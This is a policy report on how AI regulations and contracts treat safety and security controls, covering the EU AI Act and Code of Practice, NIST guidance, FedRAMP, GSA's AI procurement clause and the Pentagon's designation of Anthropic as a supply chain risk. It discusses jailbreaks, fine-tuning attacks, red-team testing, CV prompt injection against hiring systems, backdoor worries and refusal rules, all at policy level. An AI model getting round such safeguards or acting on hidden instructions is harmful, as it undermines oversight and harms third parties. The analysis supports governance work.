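Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report must describe the two kinds of mitigation separately.

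| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate, and robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks | Able to stop the attackers in the Security Goal |
| What the report describes | Each mitigation, how it meets the standard, and its limitations | The goal, each mitigation, how together they meet the goal, and the reasons for any substitutes |
| How the company tests them | Model evaluations that include attempts to defeat the mitigations | Red teaming of networks and buildings, bug bounties, integrity tests of staff, and outside reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate |

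The evaluations must consider whether each safety mitigation works as planned, whether people have got round it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. This comes close to measuring how much the mitigations reduce risk, although a company may express both risks in words such as "moderate" rather than numbers.

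Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must set measurable tiers of risk in advance, but they define those tiers mainly by what the model can do. The Code doesn't require a passing score for safeguards. Signatories must justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin in case people circumvent the safeguards, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would fail.

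Signatories must get some of this evidence from independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or an early search (such as a public call open for 20 business days) found nobody qualified. After release, they must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the first exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find.

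The AI Office normally receives the report unredacted. The public gets only a summary, and only when one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations in place, so a reader may learn that a classifier exists without learning how many hours it withstood attack.

The Code has stricter rules on reporting theft than California's law. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which weights leave their secure storage, within 5 days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

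### What the Commission can enforce

The binding duties are in the AI Act, and the Code is one way to meet them. Under Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, a company with a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

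The EU AI Act makes cybersecurity a separate duty from reducing harm. Following the Code of Practice helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce them and held what the European Commission describes as technical compliance dialogues with companies. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)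 describes a complaint tool that anyone can use to report a suspected breach by a provider of AI systems under the AI Office's supervision.

On December 2, 2026, the EU also began to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who haven't consented. This rule clearly protects third parties, since the person in a fake picture has usually never used the software that made it.

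### Attackers and victims in the AI Act

Articles 9 and 15 of the Act cover a different class, *high-risk AI systems*, which includes software that employers use to screen job applicants. Neither article applies yet. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the list of next steps in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

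The European Commission's *Article 9* is about harm to people. It requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate those that could arise in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Misuse here means use outside the system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, so it includes careless reliance as well as malice. Providers must test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Although they choose the thresholds themselves, a regulator can compare the results with them, which was not possible with OpenAI's figures for Astra.

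The European Commission's *Article 15* is mostly about whether the system works. It requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. These third parties are attackers, as Recital 76 confirms in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act by attributing the same attempts to "malicious third parties". This report uses "third parties" to mean people whom a system's use could harm, and reading Article 15 in that sense would wrongly suggest that this requirement protects them.

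If an applicant hides instructions in a CV so that a hiring system ranks it higher, the problem falls under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. If nobody tampers with the system but it marks down women who have taken maternity leave, the problem falls mainly under Article 9 and the Act's rules on training data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance. Harm that a system causes reliably, as in the second case, does not involve such a disruption.

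The Act itself does not clearly separate the two kinds of control. Recital 115, an explanatory passage on systemic-risk models, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among cybersecurity concerns, along with leaks and model theft. On that reading, a jailbreak is a security failure. The Code cites Recital 115 as a basis for Commitment 6 but not for Commitment 5, yet it puts resistance to jailbreaks in Commitment 5. That placement is better, because the encryption and background checks in Commitment 6 do not stop a customer from jailbreaking a model by rephrasing a request.

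### Theft as a route to misuse

NIST, the US standards agency, covers the two subjects in separate documents. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, starts from the harm people could deliberately do with a model. It gives developers seven voluntary objectives, the third of which is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". A developer first works out who might misuse the model and how, and then considers whether stealing it would help them.

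One footnote distinguishes the two kinds of failure more clearly than anything in the AI Act. It defines *unauthorized access* as an intrusion by someone who has been given no access, and *unauthorized use* as the abuse of legitimate access, "such as by jailbreaking a model or violating its terms of service".

In its draft AI 800-1, NIST treats theft as a route to misuse, and so connects security with decisions about development. Under the draft, a developer that relies on secrecy to prevent misuse should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. An ordinary security standard has no reason to include such a rule, because its writers assume the system will exist. But the draft covers theft only where it could lead to misuse, so it is a poor guide to protecting customers' data.

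NIST advises developers to show that a safeguard works before they rely on it. A red team should have about the same expertise, time and resources as the people it imitates, and no incentive to fail. If its members work on a harmless substitute for the real task, the substitute should be no harder than the real one. Developers should record who the testers were, what access they had and how far they got. NIST also warns that safeguards are "often brittle" and that, when it wrote, there were few techniques for judging whether they would be adequate in real conditions.

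AI 800-1 also deals with a gap in Google's framework, which relies on baseline controls to prevent misuse by Google's own staff. In an appendix, AI 800-1 suggests that developers of very dangerous models log what employees do with them, require several employees to use a model together, and keep the other safeguards on for staff.

In October 2026 NIST still listed the document as a draft. The latest version is the second public draft, from January 2025. It was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked that same month.

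### NIST's security documents

That listing is on the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an *overlay* adapts a selection of them to one kind of system. Until October 2026, the project's name included "Securing AI Systems". NIST changed the name to comply with an executive order that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The aim is still to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability.

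In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline for *predictive AI* (systems that forecast or score rather than write). To choose controls, NIST takes known attacks from Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, matches them with controls in SP 800-53, notes which of these an organisation with ordinary federal security should already have, and tailors the rest. Because this method begins with attacks on AI systems, it has no obvious way to include harms that involve no attack. The planned volume on generative AI could cover jailbreaks, which are in the catalogue, but probably not a user who simply asks a chatbot for fraudulent letters.

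One of the outline's two examples is software that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and screens them. Some of the proposed controls concern applicants, including those on consent and the quality of personal data. None concerns whether the ranking is fair, though NIST describes the list as incomplete. The list also includes a control called "Usage Restrictions". The name is misleading because in SP 800-53 the control limits components, such as mobile devices, that could damage the system, rather than what the system may do to people.

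NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The last part addresses misuse by helping potential victims defend themselves. It can help a bank withstand AI-written phishing, for example, but it does not make models less likely to produce it. The National Law Review draws practical steps from the Profile, including updating inventories, reviewing policies more often and keeping a human in the loop when AI tools act.

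The four questions from the start of this report give different answers for one control from each document:

| Control | What or whom it protects | Against whom | Who bears the loss if it fails | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: opening access to vetted users first | Third parties | Customers who would do harm | Third parties | The developer, irreversibly if it publishes the weights |
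| AI 800-1: requiring several employees to use a model together | The model; third parties | Insiders | The developer; third parties | Managers, or employees who collude |
| Overlays: least privilege, here in a hiring system | The model and applicants' data | Insiders, intruders with a stolen login, other software | The employer; applicants if their data leaks | Administrators who grant extra rights |
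| Cyber AI Profile: human approval of an AI tool's actions | The organisation; people its actions affect | The model, or an outsider steering it | The organisation first | The organisation, or a reviewer who approves everything unread |

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. In the overlay outline, its purpose is to make the model available only to "authorized and appropriate individuals". Here "appropriate" depends on a person's job, not on their conduct, so a recruiter with the right permissions can still use the system to screen out older applicants.

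### What a certificate shows

FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, is also based on SP 800-53. In the traditional process, a provider rates its service as low, moderate or high impact according to how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. It then implements the matching set of controls (323 at the moderate level), and an independent assessor tests them. If an agency accepts the remaining risk, it authorises the service, and the provider keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting them.

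A FedRAMP assessor examines how the service handles logins, encryption, logging, updates, staff screening and incident response. The only controls on use require providers to have rules of behaviour for people who use the system, and the assessor can check that those people have acknowledged them. FedRAMP doesn't measure how often a model helps with harmful requests or examine how an agency's use of the answers affects the public. Anthropic's Claude has been available through cloud services with FedRAMP High authorisation, which is good evidence that those services protect government data but doesn't show whether Claude refuses harmful requests.

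ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, addresses outsiders' interests more directly. It covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for finding and correcting problems. Certified organisations must assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. They may leave out some of the 38 controls in an annex if they justify the omission. A certificate shows that auditors found a working process that takes outsiders into account. It doesn't show that any particular model passed a test or that the harm is low, and it may cover only part of the company's business. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of excluded controls and the impact assessment.

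The UK baseline deliberately excludes most harm to outsiders. In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a voluntary code for AI security that would become the basis of a global standard. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explains that the work dealt mainly with threats to AI systems, not with safety in general or the cyber risks that AI creates for others. The government published the code in January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on it that April, and later a full European standard. Meeting this baseline is useful evidence that a company has secured its models, data and suppliers, but DSIT left out the risk that a criminal will use the company's chatbot to write malware that harms someone else.

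### One programme or two

Both kinds of control should be managed together because a failure in one can cause a failure in the other, even when no one steals the weights. For example, a developer might offer a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted security firms. Anyone who steals a firm's login gets the firm's access, so a weak password can defeat the use restriction. The reverse can also happen, since someone who jailbreaks the model could use it to attack its developer.

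Testing also links the two kinds of control. To find out what a model's restrictions achieve, evaluators may need a version without them, and that version is worth stealing. The Code therefore requires developers to consider the security risk when they give evaluators deeper access. If a safety team arranges this access without telling the security team, the most dangerous version may be poorly guarded even if each team does its own job well. Making one senior person responsible for both areas makes this less likely. The Code's example is a vice president for the whole safety and security framework, who must not also run research or products.

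One argument for separating the two kinds of control is that publishing a model's weights ends any need to keep them secret but increases the need to limit what people can do with them. A single duty covering both would either end while limits on use were still needed or require the company to guard weights it had already published.

Budgets and confidentiality are further reasons to keep the two kinds of control separate. If they share a budget, security is likely to get priority, because the company itself bears the loss from theft. Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of their defences confidential. If one report covers both kinds of control, companies can easily end up withholding the results of jailbreak tests too, even though they could publish many of these as success rates without helping anyone repeat the attack.

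These arguments are compatible if a company uses two sets of evidence to make one decision about risk. The Code broadly works this way. Signatories judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but they describe and justify safety and security mitigations separately. METR's (2025) template framework for the Code gives each kind of mitigation its own heading, followed by a shared heading for effectiveness. Under the shared heading, a company should still report separate results for safety and security.

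## The US government's contract clause on safeguarding data in AI systems

A government that buys a lot of AI can demand by contract what no law requires. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the US government buy from, drafted a clause with such demands, GSAR 552.239-7001. Most of the first draft protected the government's data, chiefly from the company selling the AI system. One paragraph would have removed that company's own restrictions on how its system could be used, and little of the rest concerned people other than the buyer and seller.

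GSA published this draft on March 6. It first allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline to April 3 after suppliers asked for more time, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a revision on June 17. Its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), says that the issue was complex and that GSA wanted feedback before deciding how to proceed. GSA then issued a third version as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that it can apply before finishing a formal rulemaking. The FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the deviation as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation. The deviation took effect on October 19.

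### The March draft, provision by provision

The official text of the March draft is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its main provisions sort as follows:

| Provision | What or whom it protects | Against whom | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of government data from other customers' data | Government data | Other customers, intruders, careless staff | System-protecting |
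| "Eyes off" handling, which limits and logs human access | Government data | The supplier's staff | System-protecting |
| Deletion when the contract ends, certified in writing | Government data and custom models | The supplier, later intruders | System-protecting |
| Ban on training AI models with government data | Government data | The supplier | System-protecting |
| Ban on foreign AI systems and components | The government's systems and data | Foreign companies and states | System-protecting |
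| Licence for any lawful government purpose | The government's freedom to use the system | The supplier | Removes use restrictions |
| No refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | The same | The supplier | Removes use restrictions |
| Tools to keep personal information out of the system | People whose details officials might enter | Officials, by accident or otherwise | Both |
| Means of human oversight | The agency; third parties | The model | Use restriction, if officials use it |
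| Work on detecting illegal or prohibited content | Third parties, among others | Users and the model | Use restriction, with no required result |
| Notice within seven days of weaker guardrails | The agency; third parties indirectly | The supplier | A source of evidence about use restrictions |

Most of the controls so far in this report help the company that runs a system keep other people out of it. GSA's draft data provisions mainly protect the government's data from the company itself. The company holds this data and could profit from training its next model on it or using it to guide advertising and sales, but the draft forbade both. An agency could check some of this directly, since the draft required the company to make its log of human access visible to the government, but it would have to rely on the company's own certificate that data had been deleted.

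In the draft, "third parties" means other companies that operate AI models, or people who might access government data without permission. The term never refers to people whom the system's use could harm.

Some of the data provisions would also have made misuse harder to catch. Developers find some misuse by having staff read conversations that a classifier has flagged. Under "eyes off" handling, staff could have read government data only as strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. A supplier that suspected an official of misuse would therefore have had to decide whether its suspicion counted as an incident before staff could read the conversations. The supplier also could not have used a jailbreak it found in an official's prompts to train a better classifier, because the training ban covered every kind of AI model.

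### Any lawful purpose

The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had objected to a similar condition in its dispute with the Pentagon. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

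GSA said the refusal rule did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. A supplier could therefore have left its refusal training unchanged, but would have had to change any classifiers and account rules that conflicted with the rule. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interprets the rule similarly, as limiting filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. The draft did not specify whether a supplier would be in breach if the model itself, rather than a filter, declined a lawful request.

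The clause didn't define "discretionary" either. The word most naturally means any limit that the law doesn't impose, which covers most use restrictions. For example, making a biological weapon is a federal crime, but that alone doesn't require a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens. A classifier that blocked such questions could well have counted as discretionary.

The rule has reasonable arguments in its favor. An elected government, unlike an AI company, makes the law and answers for what its officials do. A general-purpose filter can also block legitimate work, such as a public health laboratory's questions about the same pathogens, and an agency can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may change what it refuses.

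However, lawful uses can harm people too, particularly where the law predates the technology. The licence also extended beyond federal agencies, because GSA defined "Government" as any entity that may buy through it under two sections of federal law, which for information technology includes state and local governments. A town's police department could therefore have had the same licence as the Treasury. Anyone who stole an official's password would have had access to a system with fewer filters than the public version.

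The March draft let an agency keep a supplier's restrictions by agreeing with the supplier to change the licence and the refusal rule for an individual order. The answer to this report's fourth question, who can switch a control off, would therefore have changed from the developer to the agency placing the order.

Suppliers who resell another company's model had a more practical objection. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its AI from a provider on click-through terms it cannot negotiate, yet it would have been certifying that the provider followed every part of the clause.

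### Provisions that reach outsiders

The draft required the supplier to give the government a way to oversee the system and intervene. If the system reasoned in steps, searched documents or acted as an agent, it also had to summarise those steps and link to the sources it used. This would help an official review a doubtful decision, but the draft did not require officials to review anything.

The provision on illegal content was weaker. The supplier had to make "commercial efforts" to keep improving how it detected and reduced bias, poor performance and "illegal or prohibited content". GSA specified no test and no acceptable failure rate. As part of this work, the supplier had to run regular evaluations, which excluded the answers the system had given the government, presumably to keep them confidential.

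The seven-day notice provision, the one closest to this report's subject, required a supplier to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". The supplier also had to describe how it had evaluated the change and what harm the change might do. If "impacting lawful usage" limits the duty to guardrails that affect lawful use, a supplier could have weakened a guardrail against crime without notifying the government. On the same reading, a supplier that removed a filter to comply with the refusal rule would have had to report the removal as a decrease in safety.

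### Would harm to the public count as an incident?

The March draft required suppliers to report a confirmed or suspected incident to the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and to give daily updates until they resolved it. GSA used the federal definition of "incident" discussed at the start of this report, which covers breaches of law or policy as well as security failures.

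Three invented cases show where harm to a member of the public fits.

- **A leak.** An intruder copies benefit claimants' medical records from an agency's chatbot. This is an incident because confidentiality has failed, and it would be one even if the intruder never used the records.
- **Bad advice.** The chatbot tells a disabled veteran that he doesn't qualify for a payment. He does qualify, but he believes the answer and misses the deadline. Nobody has broken into anything, and in information security an answer that was wrong from the start is not a loss of integrity. On its own this is not an incident.
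- **An official's abuse.** An employee has the chatbot compile a file on a neighbour with whom he is in a dispute. This probably breaks the agency's acceptable use policy, so it is an incident. But "eyes off" handling makes it unlikely that the supplier would notice.

Suppliers therefore have to report harm to the public only when it comes with a security failure or a broken rule, and they have to report those even if nobody is harmed. Taken literally, "violation of law" might also cover a system that illegally discriminates between applicants. A supplier would probably not read it that way, since the definition comes from a statute on information security and the report goes to a cybersecurity agency. The report must also include the "data potentially affected" but not the people affected, which supports the narrower reading. The EU Code of Practice, by contrast, has separate deadlines for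 reporting deaths and serious harm to health.

The agency could also raise the veteran's case another way. Suppliers had to set up a channel through which the government, but not the veteran himself, could report "operational concerns" without classifying them as incidents.

### What June and October changed

The June revision dropped both provisions that removed use restrictions. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the two drafts and finds that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract or order, and only the features that the supplier sells commercially. A government customer would therefore have received roughly the same product as other customers, including its filters. Will's account of the October changes does not mention either provision being restored.

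GSA also gave the clause a new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) That is a more accurate description of the contents. Other terms changed like this:

| | March | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | When an LLM processes government data, except in common commercial products or where it is incidental | When the government is buying a product in which an LLM is a material feature |
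| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that answers are truthful and politically neutral | Suppliers must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but GSA must explain itself if it penalises a supplier for bias | The right remains, and covers bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
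| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | "At any time" |

GSA's June draft of the clause exempted LLMs inside common products such as word processors. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the October version expressly includes document and productivity tools that contain an LLM, but exempts tools that contractors use only internally. Suppliers must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, whether or not it involves a security breach.

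The seven-day notice remained in both revisions. According to Will, the October wording applies it to a material change that decreases guardrails or behavioural constraints, and doesn't mention lawful usage. This is better for outsiders, because weakening a guardrail against crime now seems to require notice. The notice still doesn't give advance warning, however. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, which could be long after it happened.

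Zava also quotes October's fuller rule on deletion, which requires written documentation and covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", where copies of government data could survive after a supplier deletes the original files. October's rule on audit trails is more explicit than March's about the limits of the record. The supplier must provide a summary of the steps that the system recorded, which the clause says is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency that has to justify a decision to the person it affects should not present the summary as the reason for the decision.

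### The reasons people gave

GSA had several aims, and protecting outsiders was not a prominent one. The clause carries out an OMB memorandum on buying AI, described below. The political neutrality rules carried out a July 2025 executive order against federal purchases of models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also asked commenters whether the June draft dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model and so alter the government's data, outputs or decisions. This last concern is about protecting the system, but tampering with a model that helps decide people's cases would also harm those people.

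Suppliers argued mostly about control and cost. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but objected to duties that developers of open-weight models could not carry out. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Another supplier group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, said that contractors could not stop commercial AI providers from having people review content. Contractors therefore also face the conflict between "eyes off" handling and misuse monitoring.

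Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this in October, when it limited the duties that contractors pass on so that they apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. The principle is right for controls on data, because a company that publishes a model but never sees government files cannot leak them. It would be a poor guide to use restrictions, because how a model responds to a harmful request depends heavily on how its author trained it.

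Civil liberties groups focused on the risk of political pressure. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the October version a significant improvement but thinks an official could still use the accuracy rule to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the government to test models for bias, but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

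The government's right to test could do more for outsiders than anything else in the clause. Agencies can test the system with the filters and settings that officials use, and they can test for "safety". An agency could measure how often the system gives dangerous help or misstates the rules for a benefit, and could suspend it if the results were bad. But the agency doesn't have to do any of this, and the clause sets no score that would require a suspension. The March draft also let GSA withhold its benchmarks and methods. The app makers' association ACT (2026) asked for a high-level description of the political neutrality benchmarks when a supplier signs. A similar description of the safety tests would let outsiders see what an agency had looked for, without giving suppliers the questions in advance.

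### Where the buyer answers to the public

Duties to the people affected by a US government AI system fall mainly on the agency that uses it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out these duties in two memoranda in April 2025. Under the one on procurement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Their contracts must also let them meet the other memorandum's rules on high-impact uses.

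That companion is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before starting a high-impact use, an agency must run tests that reflect the results expected in real use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone who did not work on the system review it. Once the use begins, the agency must monitor for harm and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

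One line of GSA's March draft connected the two subjects by requiring suppliers to hand over, on request, existing documents sufficient for the agency to complete its M-25-21 impact assessment. This division of work is sensible because the supplier knows the model and the agency knows which people its decisions affect. It fails if the supplier has never measured what the agency needs to know, because the draft didn't require suppliers to produce new documents.

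The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI put more of this into the contract. A network of public buyers backed by the European Commission updated the voluntary clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, document its tests and accept audits. If someone asks why the system produced a particular result about them, the supplier must help the public body explain the main factors and what different input would have changed the result.

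| Document | Who must produce the proof | What proof | What it can show about harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, October version | The supplier | Deletion records, audit summaries, notices of weaker guardrails | Little, unless the agency runs its own safety tests |
| M-25-22 | The agency | Contract terms on data, testing and information | Whether the agency secured the means to look for harm |
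| M-25-21 | The agency | Tests before use, a reviewed impact assessment, monitoring | What harm the agency expected and found, in high-impact uses |
| EU model clauses, full version | The supplier, for the public body | Risk and test records, audits, explanations of individual results | How the supplier handled known risks, and why one person got one result |

The veteran who got bad advice might not be covered by any of them. Nothing in his case is reportable to CISA. M-25-21 might not apply, because a chatbot that answers general questions is arguably not the principal basis for any decision, even though he lost the payment by believing it. In Europe, a system that evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits is high-risk under the AI Act, but one that only explains the rules may not be, so a buyer could reasonably choose the lighter clauses. To protect him, an agency would have to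 test its chatbot's advice against the rules for the benefit, which GSA's clause gives it the right to do.

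## The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic's usage limits as a supply chain risk

By June 2026 GSA had dropped its demand for a licence covering any lawful purpose. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had made a similar demand of Anthropic months earlier. Anthropic let the military use Claude for nearly everything, but its contract terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and launches the strike. In March 2026 the department designated the company a *supply chain risk*, a label under two laws that let agencies keep risky technology out of their systems.

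Those laws are meant to protect systems, and the department invoked them against two usage restrictions. Two federal courts reviewed the designation, each under a different law, and reached opposite results.

### How the arrangement broke down

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but always contained the two limits.

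In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The department could have tested the claim about reliability, but the argument about gaps in the law is a political judgment that officials could reasonably think was theirs to make.

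On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk determination followed on March 3.

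Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, that the model was a "black box" that might hide biases or backdoors, and that the company's terms gave it an "operational veto". He also objected to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

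### What the department had checked

Lin's order describes five controls, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Control | What or whom it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret facility clearance | Classified information | The department's counterintelligence agency granted it after 18 months of vetting |
| FedRAMP High authorisation, and the department's own Impact Levels 4 and 5 | Government data in the cloud | GSA and the department granted these in June 2025 |
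| Tests before each new model goes into use | The department's operations, and people whom the model's errors could hurt | Cloud providers and the department run the tests without Anthropic's supervision |
| Limit on mass surveillance | Americans | A contract term |
| Limit on lethal autonomous warfare | People a weapon might strike by mistake | A contract term |

The clearance and the cloud authorisations are controls that protect the system, and the government had certified both. Judge Lin cited them to show that the department had trusted the company for two years with the limits in force, and they support that conclusion well. But they are poor evidence of whether Claude would refuse an order, because the assessments behind them, like any FedRAMP assessment, did not measure refusals. The department's own tests of each model are much more direct evidence of that.

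The two limits existed only as written use restrictions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with the model. A written rule is the weakest kind of evidence in this report's ranking.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the clause, which weakens both sides' arguments. The clause could not have switched Claude off during a battle, but it also gave little protection to a person under surveillance, since it depended on the department's willingness to honour its contracts. A breach could have led to a lawsuit or the end of the contract, but only after the harm was done and only if somebody told Anthropic about it.

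### Three layers, and what Claude Gov kept of them

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three layers. Claude Gov has a reduced set.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and to refuse some tasks | Presumably similar in kind, in models tailored to national security users |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitor cannot intervene |
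| Usage policy | Users agree to avoid a list of uses | A shorter list, including the two limits |

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has removed Claude's ability to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

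Of the three layers, only training, which is built into the weights, could make Claude Gov refuse a soldier's request. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy, so they could not make the model refuse anything. Deleting them would not necessarily have given the department a model that performs every lawful task, because a model trained to respect privacy might still refuse surveillance work that its contract allowed. The negotiators were arguing over contract language, but at least some of the department's worries were about training.

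### The August ruling

Congress passed the first of the two laws, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a global market in information technology had left the department open to attack. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." such a system in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation.

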